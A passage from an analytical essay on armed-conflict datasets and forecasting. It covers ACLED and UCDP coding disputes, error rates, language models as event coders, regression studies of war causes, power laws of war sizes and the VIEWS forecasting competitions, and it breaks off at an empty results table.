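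A machine-coded row usually describes one action, such as a threat or a retreat, so a single UCDP event can correspond to several rows in GDELT. Some of those rows may be duplicates. If one newspaper blames an attack on "gunmen" and another on "militants", a program may record one attack as two. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, call automated datasets notorious for duplicates and for including things that were not events.

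Their experiment shows how hard it is to match reports of the same event. Experts from the hand-coded Global Terrorism Database sorted 500 documents from February 2022 into 371 sets, each about a single event. The database's existing text-matching software reproduced only 12 of these sets exactly, and the best method using a language model reproduced 203. When many reporters cover a war, as they did in Ukraine that month, undetected duplicates can make increased press coverage look like escalation.

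### Mexico in 2021, coded twice

ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, about 81% of the violent deaths it counted there. UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths from attacks on civilians and fighting between gangs. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and classed the rest as "unknown". *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg 2025) gives these figures in reply to ACLED researchers who had written that UCDP found only 28 civilian deaths, which was UCDP's figure for one-sided violence alone.

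A model trained on ACLED's records would learn that Mexico's violence mostly kills civilians. One trained on UCDP's would learn that the gangs are fighting a war more than twice as deadly. If whoever prepared the UCDP data treated "unknown" as "not a civilian", the model would also learn that this war kills almost no civilians. A government might respond to the first model's results by protecting residents and to the second's by trying to break up the gangs.

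Öberg, who directs UCDP, says that reports from Mexico usually lack the detail needed to tell bystanders from gang members with confidence. If so, ACLED's civilian figure is more precise than its evidence supports. The difference in total deaths is harder to explain, because ACLED defines violence more broadly and should have recorded more deaths.

Each side cites a war that it says the other covered badly. Öberg points out that ACLED's review of 2022 left the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, out of its account of the year's deadliest conflicts, while UCDP counts more than 162,000 deaths in that war. ACLED (2017) criticized UCDP for coding the civil war in South Sudan as campaigns, some lasting months, and placing each at a single point on the map. This made parts of the south and west look calmer than they may have been.

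### How often the records are wrong

In her 2012 paper *In Data We Trust?*, the Uppsala researcher Kristine Eck checked ACLED and UCDP against the notes coders had kept on each event. For Algeria in 1997, she found errors in 52% of ACLED's events (60 of 116) and 5% of UCDP's (6 of 128). For Burundi in 2000, the figures were 25% and 2%. One ACLED coder had confused two places called Musumba and put a clash about 150 km from where it happened.

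Many of ACLED's errors made a location look more exact than it was. ACLED gave an exact location for 77% of violent events, compared with 29% in UCDP's data. Since coders often used a town's coordinates for fighting that took place somewhere in the surrounding countryside, a researcher could wrongly conclude that wars happen in towns. ACLED also counted a report of three weeks of fighting as 21 events, one for each day, while UCDP counted it as a single event.

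Eck chose Algeria and Burundi because ACLED's coders had written unusually full notes there, so the error rates may not hold for other countries. The rates also date from ACLED's early years. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACLED now employs about 200 regional experts, who review the data in several rounds. ACLED has probably improved since Eck's check, but neither source is disinterested, because Eck worked at Uppsala and two of Semnani's co-authors work at ACLED.

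Checking a row against a news report cannot show whether the report was right. In Good Authority, the political scientist Nils Weidmann describes a test he published in 2015 using US and coalition military records from Afghanistan. He matched 1,077 deadly clashes from 2008 and 2009 with events that UCDP had coded from international news. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the military's location, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas, where there are fewer witnesses. Casualty counts matched in about half the cases, and the media did not systematically exaggerate or understate them.

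An earlier study had found that media and military records of the conflict in Afghanistan agreed well. Weidmann showed that the agreement disappears at the finer geographic scales that researchers use to study local violence. News-based data may therefore be good enough to compare provinces but not villages.

The test in Afghanistan covered only events that reached the international news. Many never do, and ACLED says that remote and insurgent-held parts of Afghanistan have long had poor coverage. Quiet events, such as troop movements, are the worst recorded. Öberg cites a comparison of the troop movements in Darfur recorded by ACLED with those logged by the peacekeeping mission there, which found that no movement appeared in both. This is a serious gap for forecasting, because troop movements can signal a coming attack.

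Uneven coverage can also make something look like a cause of violence when it isn't. If reporters hear about more attacks in places with mobile phone service, a model may show phones increasing violence even if they don't. Forecasting systems built on these data inherit such gaps, and uneven news coverage also affects language models' forecasts.

UCDP gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each event, but all three depend on what the sources reported. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed UCDP's coders to estimate how many deaths the reports miss. They consider the resulting range more realistic than UCDP's low-to-high range.

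### Language models as coders

Language models can apply a codebook in many languages, but so far they do this work less well than trained people. Semnani and colleagues gave models news articles in 20 languages and asked for the type of event, the actors and other details. The best system not trained on ACLED's examples had an F1 of 58.3%, and models trained on them scored about 20 points higher. Naming the actors was especially hard, partly because many local armed groups have no Wikipedia page.

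Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested four small general-purpose models on events in Nigeria and Cameroon. The models matched ACLED's category in 62% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 97% for two models trained on ACLED's African data. Google's Gemma 3 4B classed up to 18.29% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding phrases that made an armed group sound illegitimate changed up to two-thirds of a model's answers in Cameroon, so such a model's coding would partly reflect the journalist's opinion.

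Muki and Owolabi also report bias in the specially trained models, but this evidence is weaker. In Nigeria, one of these models classed state forces' actions as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often than it did those of non-state groups. Its error rates for the two groups of actors did not differ significantly, so it may have reproduced a difference already present in ACLED's labels.

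A fuller codebook helps models classify events, though they do not follow it reliably. He and colleagues found that adding explanations and worked examples raised the average F1 of four models from 0.457 to 0.633 across PLOVER's 15 categories. An older system with handwritten rules reached 0.824. Reversing only the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers.

The general-purpose models in these two 2026 studies have at most nine billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models would presumably make fewer mistakes, although Gu and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger models in their tests. When a report left out a fact such as the number of dead, most of the models they tested noticed only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up a value. This may be the most damaging error for conflict data, because "unknown" is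 an essential answer in a place like Mexico.

Gu and colleagues had better results when experts used a model's answers as suggestions, which cut coding time by 25%. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more often than with the model, so some of the model's apparent errors are ordinary disagreements about what a report means.

### What no column holds

UCDP records what the two sides say they are fighting over. Högbladh warns that this "says nothing about why the parties are fighting". The row can be the same whether a government masses troops because it expects an attack or because it is about to launch one. There is no column for what generals think the other side is planning, or for what villagers fear will happen if the army leaves. Researchers could add a column for Iran's fortieth-day mourning ceremonies, but someone would first have to know that the ceremonies mattered.

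Quantitative researchers reply that others can correct a written rule but often can't correct an expert's unspoken judgement. Scholars have repeatedly corrected the Correlates of War rules. *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch 2004) added wars that the project had missed, after Gleditsch and a colleague had revised its list of states. *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0* (Noonan and Teorell 2023) kept the threshold of 1,000 deaths but added many more nineteenth-century non-Western states. Gibler and Miller (2023) recoded threats and uses of force between states since 1816 and changed several rules that they found ambiguous. Eck could criticise ACLED only because its coders had left notes.

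This is a good argument for writing rules down, but UCDP's data also depend on its coders' unspoken judgement. The coders are permanent employees who often follow the same countries for years, and they ask area specialists about unclear cases. When a report says "dozens", they usually record 24 but may choose another number if the context suggests one. UCDP keeps a record of these decisions but does not include it in the public dataset.

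## Statistical studies of the causes of war

J. David Singer named the Correlates of War project after the measurable conditions that tend to accompany war, which he hoped its data would reveal. Researchers look for these correlates mainly with regressions. They make one row of data for each country, or each pair of countries, in each year and record whether a war started. Then they estimate how much the chance of war changes with a variable such as income or type of government when the other variables in the model stay the same. Some of the correlates have held up through decades of reanalysis, but they have not been much help in predicting where the next war will start.

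### Wars between states

The best-known finding is that democracies almost never go to war with each other, although they fight other kinds of states fairly often. In 1988 the political scientist Jack Levy described this as being as close as anything in the study of international relations to an empirical law.

Sceptics replied that wars are rare, and that for much of the time since 1816 democracies were rare too, so chance alone would have produced few wars between them. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as one observation. Small and Singer's 50 wars between states contained 209 pairs of opponents. Suppose that 5% of all pairs of states consisted of two democracies, and that democracy made no difference. If the 209 pairs were independent draws, the chance that none joined two democracies would be 0.95²⁰⁹, or about 1 in 45,000. But many of those pairs came from the same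 few large wars, and a state that joined a world war chose a side rather than each enemy separately. If each war is a single draw, the chance is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) points to considerable evidence that pairs of states do not come into conflict independently.

Chance has become a weaker explanation for the peace between democracies since 1945, because there are now far more pairs of democracies and they still don't fight. It is harder to show that democracy is the reason they don't. During the Cold War most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union, which gave them another motive for keeping the peace. The finding also concerns settled democracies. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that countries still moving towards democracy are more likely than others to go to war. Forecasters can use the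 democratic peace mainly to rule out some pairs of states. It doesn't help much with the remaining pairs, nearly all of which also stay at peace in any given year.

Vasquez (1987), in *The Steps to War*, tried to fit the Correlates of War project's separate findings into a sequence. A state that feels threatened by another of similar strength makes alliances, builds up its forces and bargains harder. Vasquez argued that these steps make war between equals more likely, although realists, who think states must rely on power to stay safe, recommend them. In later work he made territory central, because disputes over land, especially between neighbours, are more likely to end in war than disputes over policy or over who governs.

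A state may also arm because it sees a war coming, in which case the build-up is a symptom rather than a cause. Vasquez called his account an artificial construct and offered it mainly as a guide to which patterns precede wars and which factors might be causes. He also had few cases, since the project counted only 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, and the patterns changed over time. He cites Levy's finding that alliances preceded 60% of the wars of the twentieth century but only 14% to 35% of the wars in each of the previous four centuries. A model fitted to the earlier centuries would probably have misjudged alliances in the twentieth.

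Rivalry, meaning repeated conflict between the same two states, may be a steadier warning sign. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured how long each pair of states stayed at peace between conflicts from 1816 to 2014. The intervals followed a power law, meaning that the chance of an interval of t years is proportional to t^−α. Once peace has lasted t years, the chance that it breaks down in the next year is therefore roughly (α − 1)/t, so a pair of states at peace for twenty years runs about half the risk of a pair at peace for ten. Mueller and Rauh found a similar decline in the risk of relapse within countries.

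### Two models of civil war

Much of the statistical work on civil war descends from two articles. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, used a row for each country in each year and asked whether a civil war started. They counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Their model is a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

Here p is the chance that a civil war starts in that country that year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e^β₁. The eleven variables are income per person, population, mountainous terrain, territory in separate pieces, oil exports, recent independence, recent political instability, level of democracy, ethnic diversity, religious diversity, and whether a war was already under way.

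Fearon and Laitin found that, at the same level of income, ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war. They also found that long wars had been accumulating since the 1950s, with no sudden surge caused by the end of the Cold War. These findings contradicted a common view in the 1990s that civil wars came from ethnic hatred let loose by the end of the Cold War. They argued instead that poor and unstable countries have weak governments, whose corrupt and clumsy armies make it easier for rural guerrillas to recruit and survive.

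The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler studied the outbreak of civil war in five-year periods. An early version of their study covered 161 countries in eight periods from 1960 to 1999, which gives 1,288 possible observations. In 73 of these, a country that began the period at peace fell into civil war. The published article, *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004), compared two groups of variables. The grievance variables were inequality, a lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions. The other group measured the opportunity to build a rebel army, and included exports of primary commodities, which rebels can loot or tax, and low schooling, which makes recruits cheap to hire. The opportunity variables explained the outbreak of civil war better than the grievance variables did.

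Collier told the press that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend". Fearon recounts in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* that countries at risk were then advised to diversify their economies and visibly spend commodity income on social services, while everyone else was advised to refuse to do business with rebels. By the end of 2002, the New York Times had listed these policy implications among the year's ideas. One regression linking commodity exports to civil war was weak evidence for this much advice. The commodity measure combined oil with crops, so it could not show that looting was the mechanism. Collier and Hoeffler also admitted that good proxies for grievance are hard to find, and a badly measured grievance will look unimportant even if it isn't.

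Fearon and Laitin interpret low income as a sign of a weak state, while Collier and Hoeffler take it to mean that young men give up little by joining a rebellion. The same income coefficient is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires evidence from within particular wars, which researchers later sought through case studies.

Population, poverty and recent war are the variables most consistently associated with conflict across studies of this kind. The effect of population is partly due to how conflict is defined. If a conflict counts once it kills 25 people, or 1,000, whatever the size of the country, India will reach the threshold sooner than Fiji.

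Poverty is a less reliable predictor of civil conflict than it looks. In *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) took 34 variables that earlier researchers had proposed and searched the 2³⁴ possible models for the variables that were consistently selected. By their method, past conflict was the strongest predictor, and economic and political factors mattered less than colonial origin and religion. In one of their examples, a country with twice the income had a chance of civil conflict between 1992 and 2017 that was about 10.5 percentage points lower. When they added political rights and infant mortality to the model, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

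Jetter and colleagues say they hand-picked that example to make a point. It does not rule out poverty as a cause of war. Infant mortality is itself close to a measure of poverty (its correlation with income is −0.82), so the effects of the two are hard to separate in a regression that includes both.

### Significant variables, weak forecasts

A variable can be statistically significant and still be nearly useless for prediction. Suppose that half of 10,000 country-years belong to oil exporters. Civil war starts in 2% of the exporters' years and 1% of the others, or 100 onsets against 50. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so the association with oil would be highly significant. But if an analyst raised an alarm for every exporter every year, 98% of the alarms would be false, and a third of the onsets would still be missed. Forecasting each group's own rate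 instead of the overall rate of 1.5% would improve the Brier score only from 0.01478 to 0.01475.

*The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable in the two famous models with what it added to the model's predictions, and found that the two often did not match. It concluded that research on large datasets had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would start. People were still basing policy advice on those results.

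A later team put Fearon and Laitin's model through a test on new years. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, took the model's estimate for each country in 1999, the last year of the original data, and projected it over the following decade:

P(onset by year N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₉₉₉)^(N − 1999)

The test covered 1,310 country-years from 2000 to 2009, in which 40 new conflicts began. Nigeria's estimate was 15% for 2000 and had accumulated to 54% by 2004. The accumulation restarts after a new conflict begins.

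| Alarm threshold | Onsets caught (of 40) | False alarms | Precision | Onsets the same number of random alarms would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 | 6.5% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 | 5.8% | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 | 4.6% | 15.8 |

At a threshold of 0.1, precision is 15/260 (5.8%), recall is 15/40 (37.5%), and F1 is 0.10. The model did about twice as well as random alarms would. The perfect precision at 0.5 is based on two onsets, both in Nigeria.

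The model's Brier score was about 0.03, which to two decimal places is no better than the score from forecasting the base rate for every country in every year. The base rate was 40/1,310, or 3.05%, so that forecast would have scored 0.0305 × 0.9695, or 0.0296.

Fearon and Laitin have a good defence, since they set out to explain civil wars, not to forecast them. In 2012 a New York Times opinion piece cited their article as evidence that political scientists forecast badly, and members of Congress used the argument to oppose funding such research. Ward and colleagues themselves call the charge "wildly off the mark". The re-test was also harsh because it froze the predictors at their 1999 values, so a country whose government collapsed in 2003 kept its old score. It also took its onsets from UCDP, which counts conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, whereas Fearon and Laitin had studied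 wars that killed at least 1,000 people.

Another problem is that Ward and colleagues scored the chance of at least one onset by 2009 against whether an onset happened in 2009 itself. The expected number of onsets therefore rose from 1.9 in 2000 to 13.1 in 2009, while the actual number never exceeded six in any year. A country with a steady risk of 2% a year would have been above the 0.1 threshold every year from 2005 onwards. This mismatch probably caused most of the 245 false alarms. Using annual probabilities would not have fixed the model, though. In 2000, when the annual and cumulative figures are the same, it predicted none of the three onsets at that threshold. Its AUC, which depends only on how it ranks countries, ranged from 0.43, worse than chance, to 0.75 in individual years.

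A real cause can be a weak predictor, so poor prediction does not rule out a correct explanation. Smoking causes lung cancer but is a poor guide to which smoker will fall ill this year. Epidemiologists, however, have plenty of other evidence that smoking causes cancer. For civil war, the regressions were a large part of the evidence, and a significant coefficient in observational data does not establish a cause. Ward and colleagues seem right that researchers should be wary of claiming to explain civil war just because several variables are significant.

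Their own alternative used monthly data, including news reports of clashes and threats between governments and their opponents. Out of sample, it correctly identified 199 of 286 cases with 33 false alarms, a precision of 86%. That figure isn't directly comparable with 5.8%, because the newer model had a different target. It predicted whether a conflict was going on in a given month, and one was going on in 14% of months. Much of its success may come from identifying wars that had already started.

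### The Political Instability Task Force

The CIA funded a group of academics, the Political Instability Task Force, to identify which stable countries were about to become unstable. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates et al., 2010) describes the result. The group defined instability to include civil wars, genocides, the collapse of a state and the overthrow of a democracy, and used existing datasets and area experts to identify cases. They found 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003, of which 117 had usable data.

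Instability began in only 1.9% of country-years, so the Task Force borrowed the case-control design that medical researchers use for rare diseases. It matched each onset with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, it drew three countries there that had no instability from 1965 to 1971, and compared conditions in all four countries in 1967. Matching by region and year kept differences between Africa and Europe, or between the 1960s and the 1990s, from driving the results.

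The Political Instability Task Force's model forecast instability two years ahead with only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with "factionalism", where polarised blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in full autocracies. The model correctly classified just over 80% of both onsets and stable cases. On the same data, a model using Fearon and Laitin's variables identified 69% of civil war onsets, compared with 81% for one using the Task Force's. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the simple model, although later machine-learning systems have had far more data.

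That 80% comes from a sample in which a quarter of the cases were onsets. In the real world, the share is closer to one in sixty. The Task Force therefore ran a second test on all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004, estimating the model for each year from earlier data only. Flagging the riskiest fifth of countries would have caught 18 of 21 onsets, with 233 false alarms. Recall is 86%, but precision is 18/251, or 7.2%, which is still more than four times the base rate of 1.7%. The resulting watch list would have about 25 countries a year, of which roughly two were heading for a crisis. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, describes such models as a supplement to analysts' traditional work, and this list would suit that use.

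The 7.2% is not comparable with the 5.8% from the re-test of Fearon and Laitin because the tasks differ too much. By the Task Force's own list, nine of its 21 onsets were regime changes without a civil war. The Task Force also updated its predictors every year.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data behind "factionalism" include some low-level violence, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest to the model and found that the effect of factionalism hardly changed. This answers Vreeland fairly well, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias, since someone who codes a past year may know that the country later collapsed.

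The ten-year test also leaked information from the test years into the model. The Task Force estimated each year's coefficients from earlier data, but it had chosen its four variables using data from the whole period up to 2003. The cleanest evidence of the model's accuracy comes from four onsets that the Task Force added to its list after building the model, three of which were in the riskiest fifth.

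Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the Task Force's model over a longer period. Its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the Task Force had used for its test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explain only part of the decline; they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time. They are probably right, because the problems are so widespread, but the peak could also have arisen if the Task Force chose its variables with that decade in view. Either way, a model's accuracy in one decade is weak evidence of its accuracy in the next.

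### The sizes of wars and the long peace

Since 1945 the major powers have fought no war on the scale of the two world wars. Some scholars see this "long peace" as evidence of a lasting decline in war. Whether the data support that view depends on how wars vary in size.

Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that war sizes follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, more than 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked like those in a random process. This is compatible with what Okamoto and colleagues found, because the worldwide count of wars combines many pairs of states and can look random even if each pair's history affects its own future.

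For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimated that the chance of a war of size x is proportional to x^−1.53. The share of these wars above a given size then falls to about 30% (10^−0.53) of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size. By this estimate, of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 30% kill at least 100,000, 9% at least a million and 2.6% at least ten million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. With an exponent this low, the average does not stabilize as more wars are added, because one enormous war can always change it.

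Clauset imagines what would happen if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these Americans would pass long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

The long peace since the Second World War could be a run of luck. Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories with no underlying change in the size of wars, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the historical record. In these simulations, 62% of histories contained a stretch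 at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, the pattern would take about another century to become statistically distinguishable from luck.

There may still have been a real improvement, since with so few large wars the test could easily miss one. Clauset says only that a dramatic shift is unlikely. Other statisticians have found change using methods built for heavy-tailed data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and put the most likely break at 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of breaks and found some in the nineteenth century, some around the world wars and one near the end of the Cold War. They also cite an analysis that put the break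 at 1965. Careful analyses of much the same wars give very different dates, which suggests that the data cannot pin the change down.

Some apparent trends come from the choice of denominator. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, while 190 states form 17,955. If the number of wars a year stayed the same as the world went from 50 states to 190, the number of wars per pair would fall by 93%. Dividing deaths by world population has a similar effect because population has grown so much. Fagan and colleagues defend that measure as an estimate of a person's risk of dying in a war. That risk is worth knowing, but the measure doesn't show whether wars have become smaller or rarer.

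The tail also depends on a few badly recorded wars. Common estimates put the death toll of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China at about 20 million, including deaths from famine and disease. The Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's later phase and an unknown number for the earlier phase.

Researchers have started looking for the same patterns inside single wars. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for the sizes of violent events, with lower values during the deadliest periods. A falling exponent might one day serve as a warning, but the researchers chose the periods using events they already knew about, and they do not claim to predict when a conflict will reach a tipping point.

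For government advisers, the important uncertainty is how likely the largest wars are. Clauset estimates that, if Richardson's model still holds, there is a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War over a hundred years. If the world became safer around 1950, the chance is lower, but five large wars in 64 years are too few to show by how much.

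## Machine learning and live conflict forecasts

Clauset's estimate of how often enormous wars occur covers a century, but a ministry or an aid agency wants to know which countries, and preferably which districts, will have fighting next spring. Several research groups now publish such forecasts every month. They use machine learning, which finds flexible rules in data instead of starting from a formula with a few chosen variables. Because the forecasts appear before the events, anyone can check them.

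The main example is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed. According to PRIO (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts, partly for internal planning, but the VIEWS team rarely learns how they use them, because the subject is politically sensitive. Outsiders can measure how accurate the forecasts are but can't tell whether the forecasts have changed any decisions.

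### How VIEWS makes a forecast

VIEWS mainly forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, the UCDP category in which at least one side is a government. One set of forecasts covers each country in each month. The other covers grid cells half a degree on each side, or about 55 km by 55 km near the equator. There are 13,110 such cells in Africa and the Middle East. The forecasts run up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) lists the inputs as past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes a country-level model with more than 400 variables that the VIEWS team built for its first forecasting competition.

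That model was a random forest, a common choice in this field. A decision tree sorts past cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than ten people died in the country in the last six months, until the cases in each group have similar outcomes. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each built from a random sample of the cases and limited to a random choice of variables for each question, so a single unusual case has little influence.

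VIEWS combines several models into an ensemble. For a simple average of forecasts, there is an exact formula that shows why this helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts around their average

Suppose three models forecast 10, 40 and 100 deaths, and 60 people die. Their squared errors are 2,500, 400 and 1,600, which average 1,500. The ensemble forecast, the mean of the three, is 50, and its squared error is 100. This equals the average error of 1,500 minus the variance of the three forecasts, which is 1,400. Because variance can't be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average, though it can be larger than that of the best member.

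The mean number of deaths is a poor summary of conflict risk. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give a mean of 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. Researchers have therefore started to forecast a probability distribution of deaths. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) does this with two models for each grid cell. The first estimates the chance that anyone dies in a given month. The second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates the distribution of the number of deaths if there are any. The two are combined into a forecast of 1,000 values. If the first model gives a 12% chance of deaths, 880 of the values are zeros and 120 are random draws from the second model's distribution. An analyst can then estimate the chance of more than 100 deaths by counting the values above 100.

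### News topics and event counts

Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh's system, conflictforecast.org, adds the content of news reports. For the version that their team entered in a VIEWS competition, they summarized more than six million newspaper articles as 15 topics. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats a topic as a set of words that tend to appear together and each article as a mixture of topics, so nobody has to decide in advance which words signal trouble. A random forest then forecasts conflict from these topics and the country's conflict history. News is especially useful for countries that have had ten quiet years, where Mueller and Rauh had found that conflict history predicts about as well as a coin toss. Most other information on these countries, such as income or type of government, hardly changes from month to month.

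ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of violent events in the coming months, whereas VIEWS forecasts the number of deaths. CAST has separate figures for battles, for explosions and other remote violence, and for violence against civilians. A rise in CAST's forecast may therefore mean many small clashes, while one massacre would raise VIEWS's forecast more.

### The competition of 2020–21

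In March 2020 the VIEWS team invited researchers to forecast how violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Fifteen teams took part. They had data up to August 2020 and had to submit by the end of September. The target was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths:

change = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last known month + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as one from 1,000 to 2,700. A rise from 0 deaths to 10 (2.4) counts about the same as one from 10 to 100 (2.2), so the target mixed the outbreak of a conflict with the escalation of an existing one.

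Accounts of the competition's results differ. *The Results of a Prediction Competition...* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre 2022) reports that models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, which the same three researchers wrote with many others, says that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures. Much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline and score. Every country-level entry beat VIEWS's own random forest, but "no change" beat every country-level entry on a score the organisers had designed, which added a penalty to absolute error for getting the direction wrong. Deaths don't change in most months, so absolute error rewards forecasts of little or no change. The independent scoring committee thought this made the score useless for choosing a winner and ranked the entries by squared error instead.

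The ensemble of all the entries did better than the average entry, as the formula guarantees for squared error with equal weights. The best individual models did better than the ensemble. The winning model at grid level, by Vito D'Orazio and Yu Lin, relied on the history of violence. It did poorly at country level, where other variables seem to help more.

The six-month test was also very short. Abrupt changes in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Mali and Mozambique dominated the scores, so a model could move up the ranking by predicting one of them correctly. Reassuringly, the ranking was similar on a longer test covering 2017 to 2019.

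### The 2023/24 challenge

For the next competition, 13 teams submitted 24 models that forecast the number of deaths as a probability distribution. They had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as deaths:

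CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* compares two example forecasts, where lower scores are better. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1, and B scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, A scores 0.9² × 101, or about 82, and B scores 30 again. B has the better average over one peaceful month and one deadly one. But 87% of country-months have no deaths, and B would have the better average only if more than about 36% of months were deadly.

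The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks. "Conflictology" treats the death tolls of a country's last 12 months of data as 12 equally likely outcomes for each future month. These are the CRPS values of three benchmarks at country level:

| Year | Always zero | Last known month repeated | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
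| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |

The organisers attribute the repeated-month benchmark's poor scores in 2021–2023 to new wars it didn't predict. That can't be right for 2023. The score for "always zero" equals the average number of deaths, which was about 54 per country per month, so the benchmark's average error of 679 must come mostly from predicted deaths that never happened. This is almost certainly because the last known month was October 2022, just before a truce ended the war in Tigray. Conflictology scored much better with the same data because, if one month out of 12 is extreme and the forecast month is peaceful, the extreme month adds only (1/12)², or 1/144, of its death toll to the score.

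In February 2025, with the live test more than half over, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both country and grid level. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius followed closely at country level. It assigns a probability to each move a country can make between predefined states of conflict. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models ended up first among the contestants at grid level. Conflictology was a benchmark rather than a contestant, so this ranking doesn't show whether their models overtook it.

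Conflictology assigns zero probability to war in a country that has been at peace for 12 months. It could still lead because accurate warnings about rare events improve the score very little. Suppose there is a 2% chance that 500 people will die in such a country and a 98% chance that nobody will. Forecasting zero deaths gives an expected CRPS of 0.02 × 500, or 10. Forecasting the exact probabilities gives 0.02 × 0.98 × 500, or 9.8. So a perfect estimate of the risk improves the score by only 2%, although it might be the most valuable forecast in the system.

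The gains at grid level are small too. These are the CRPS values for the main model by Mittermaier and colleagues on the six test years:

| Year | Always zero | Best simple benchmark | Mittermaier and colleagues | Gain over best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
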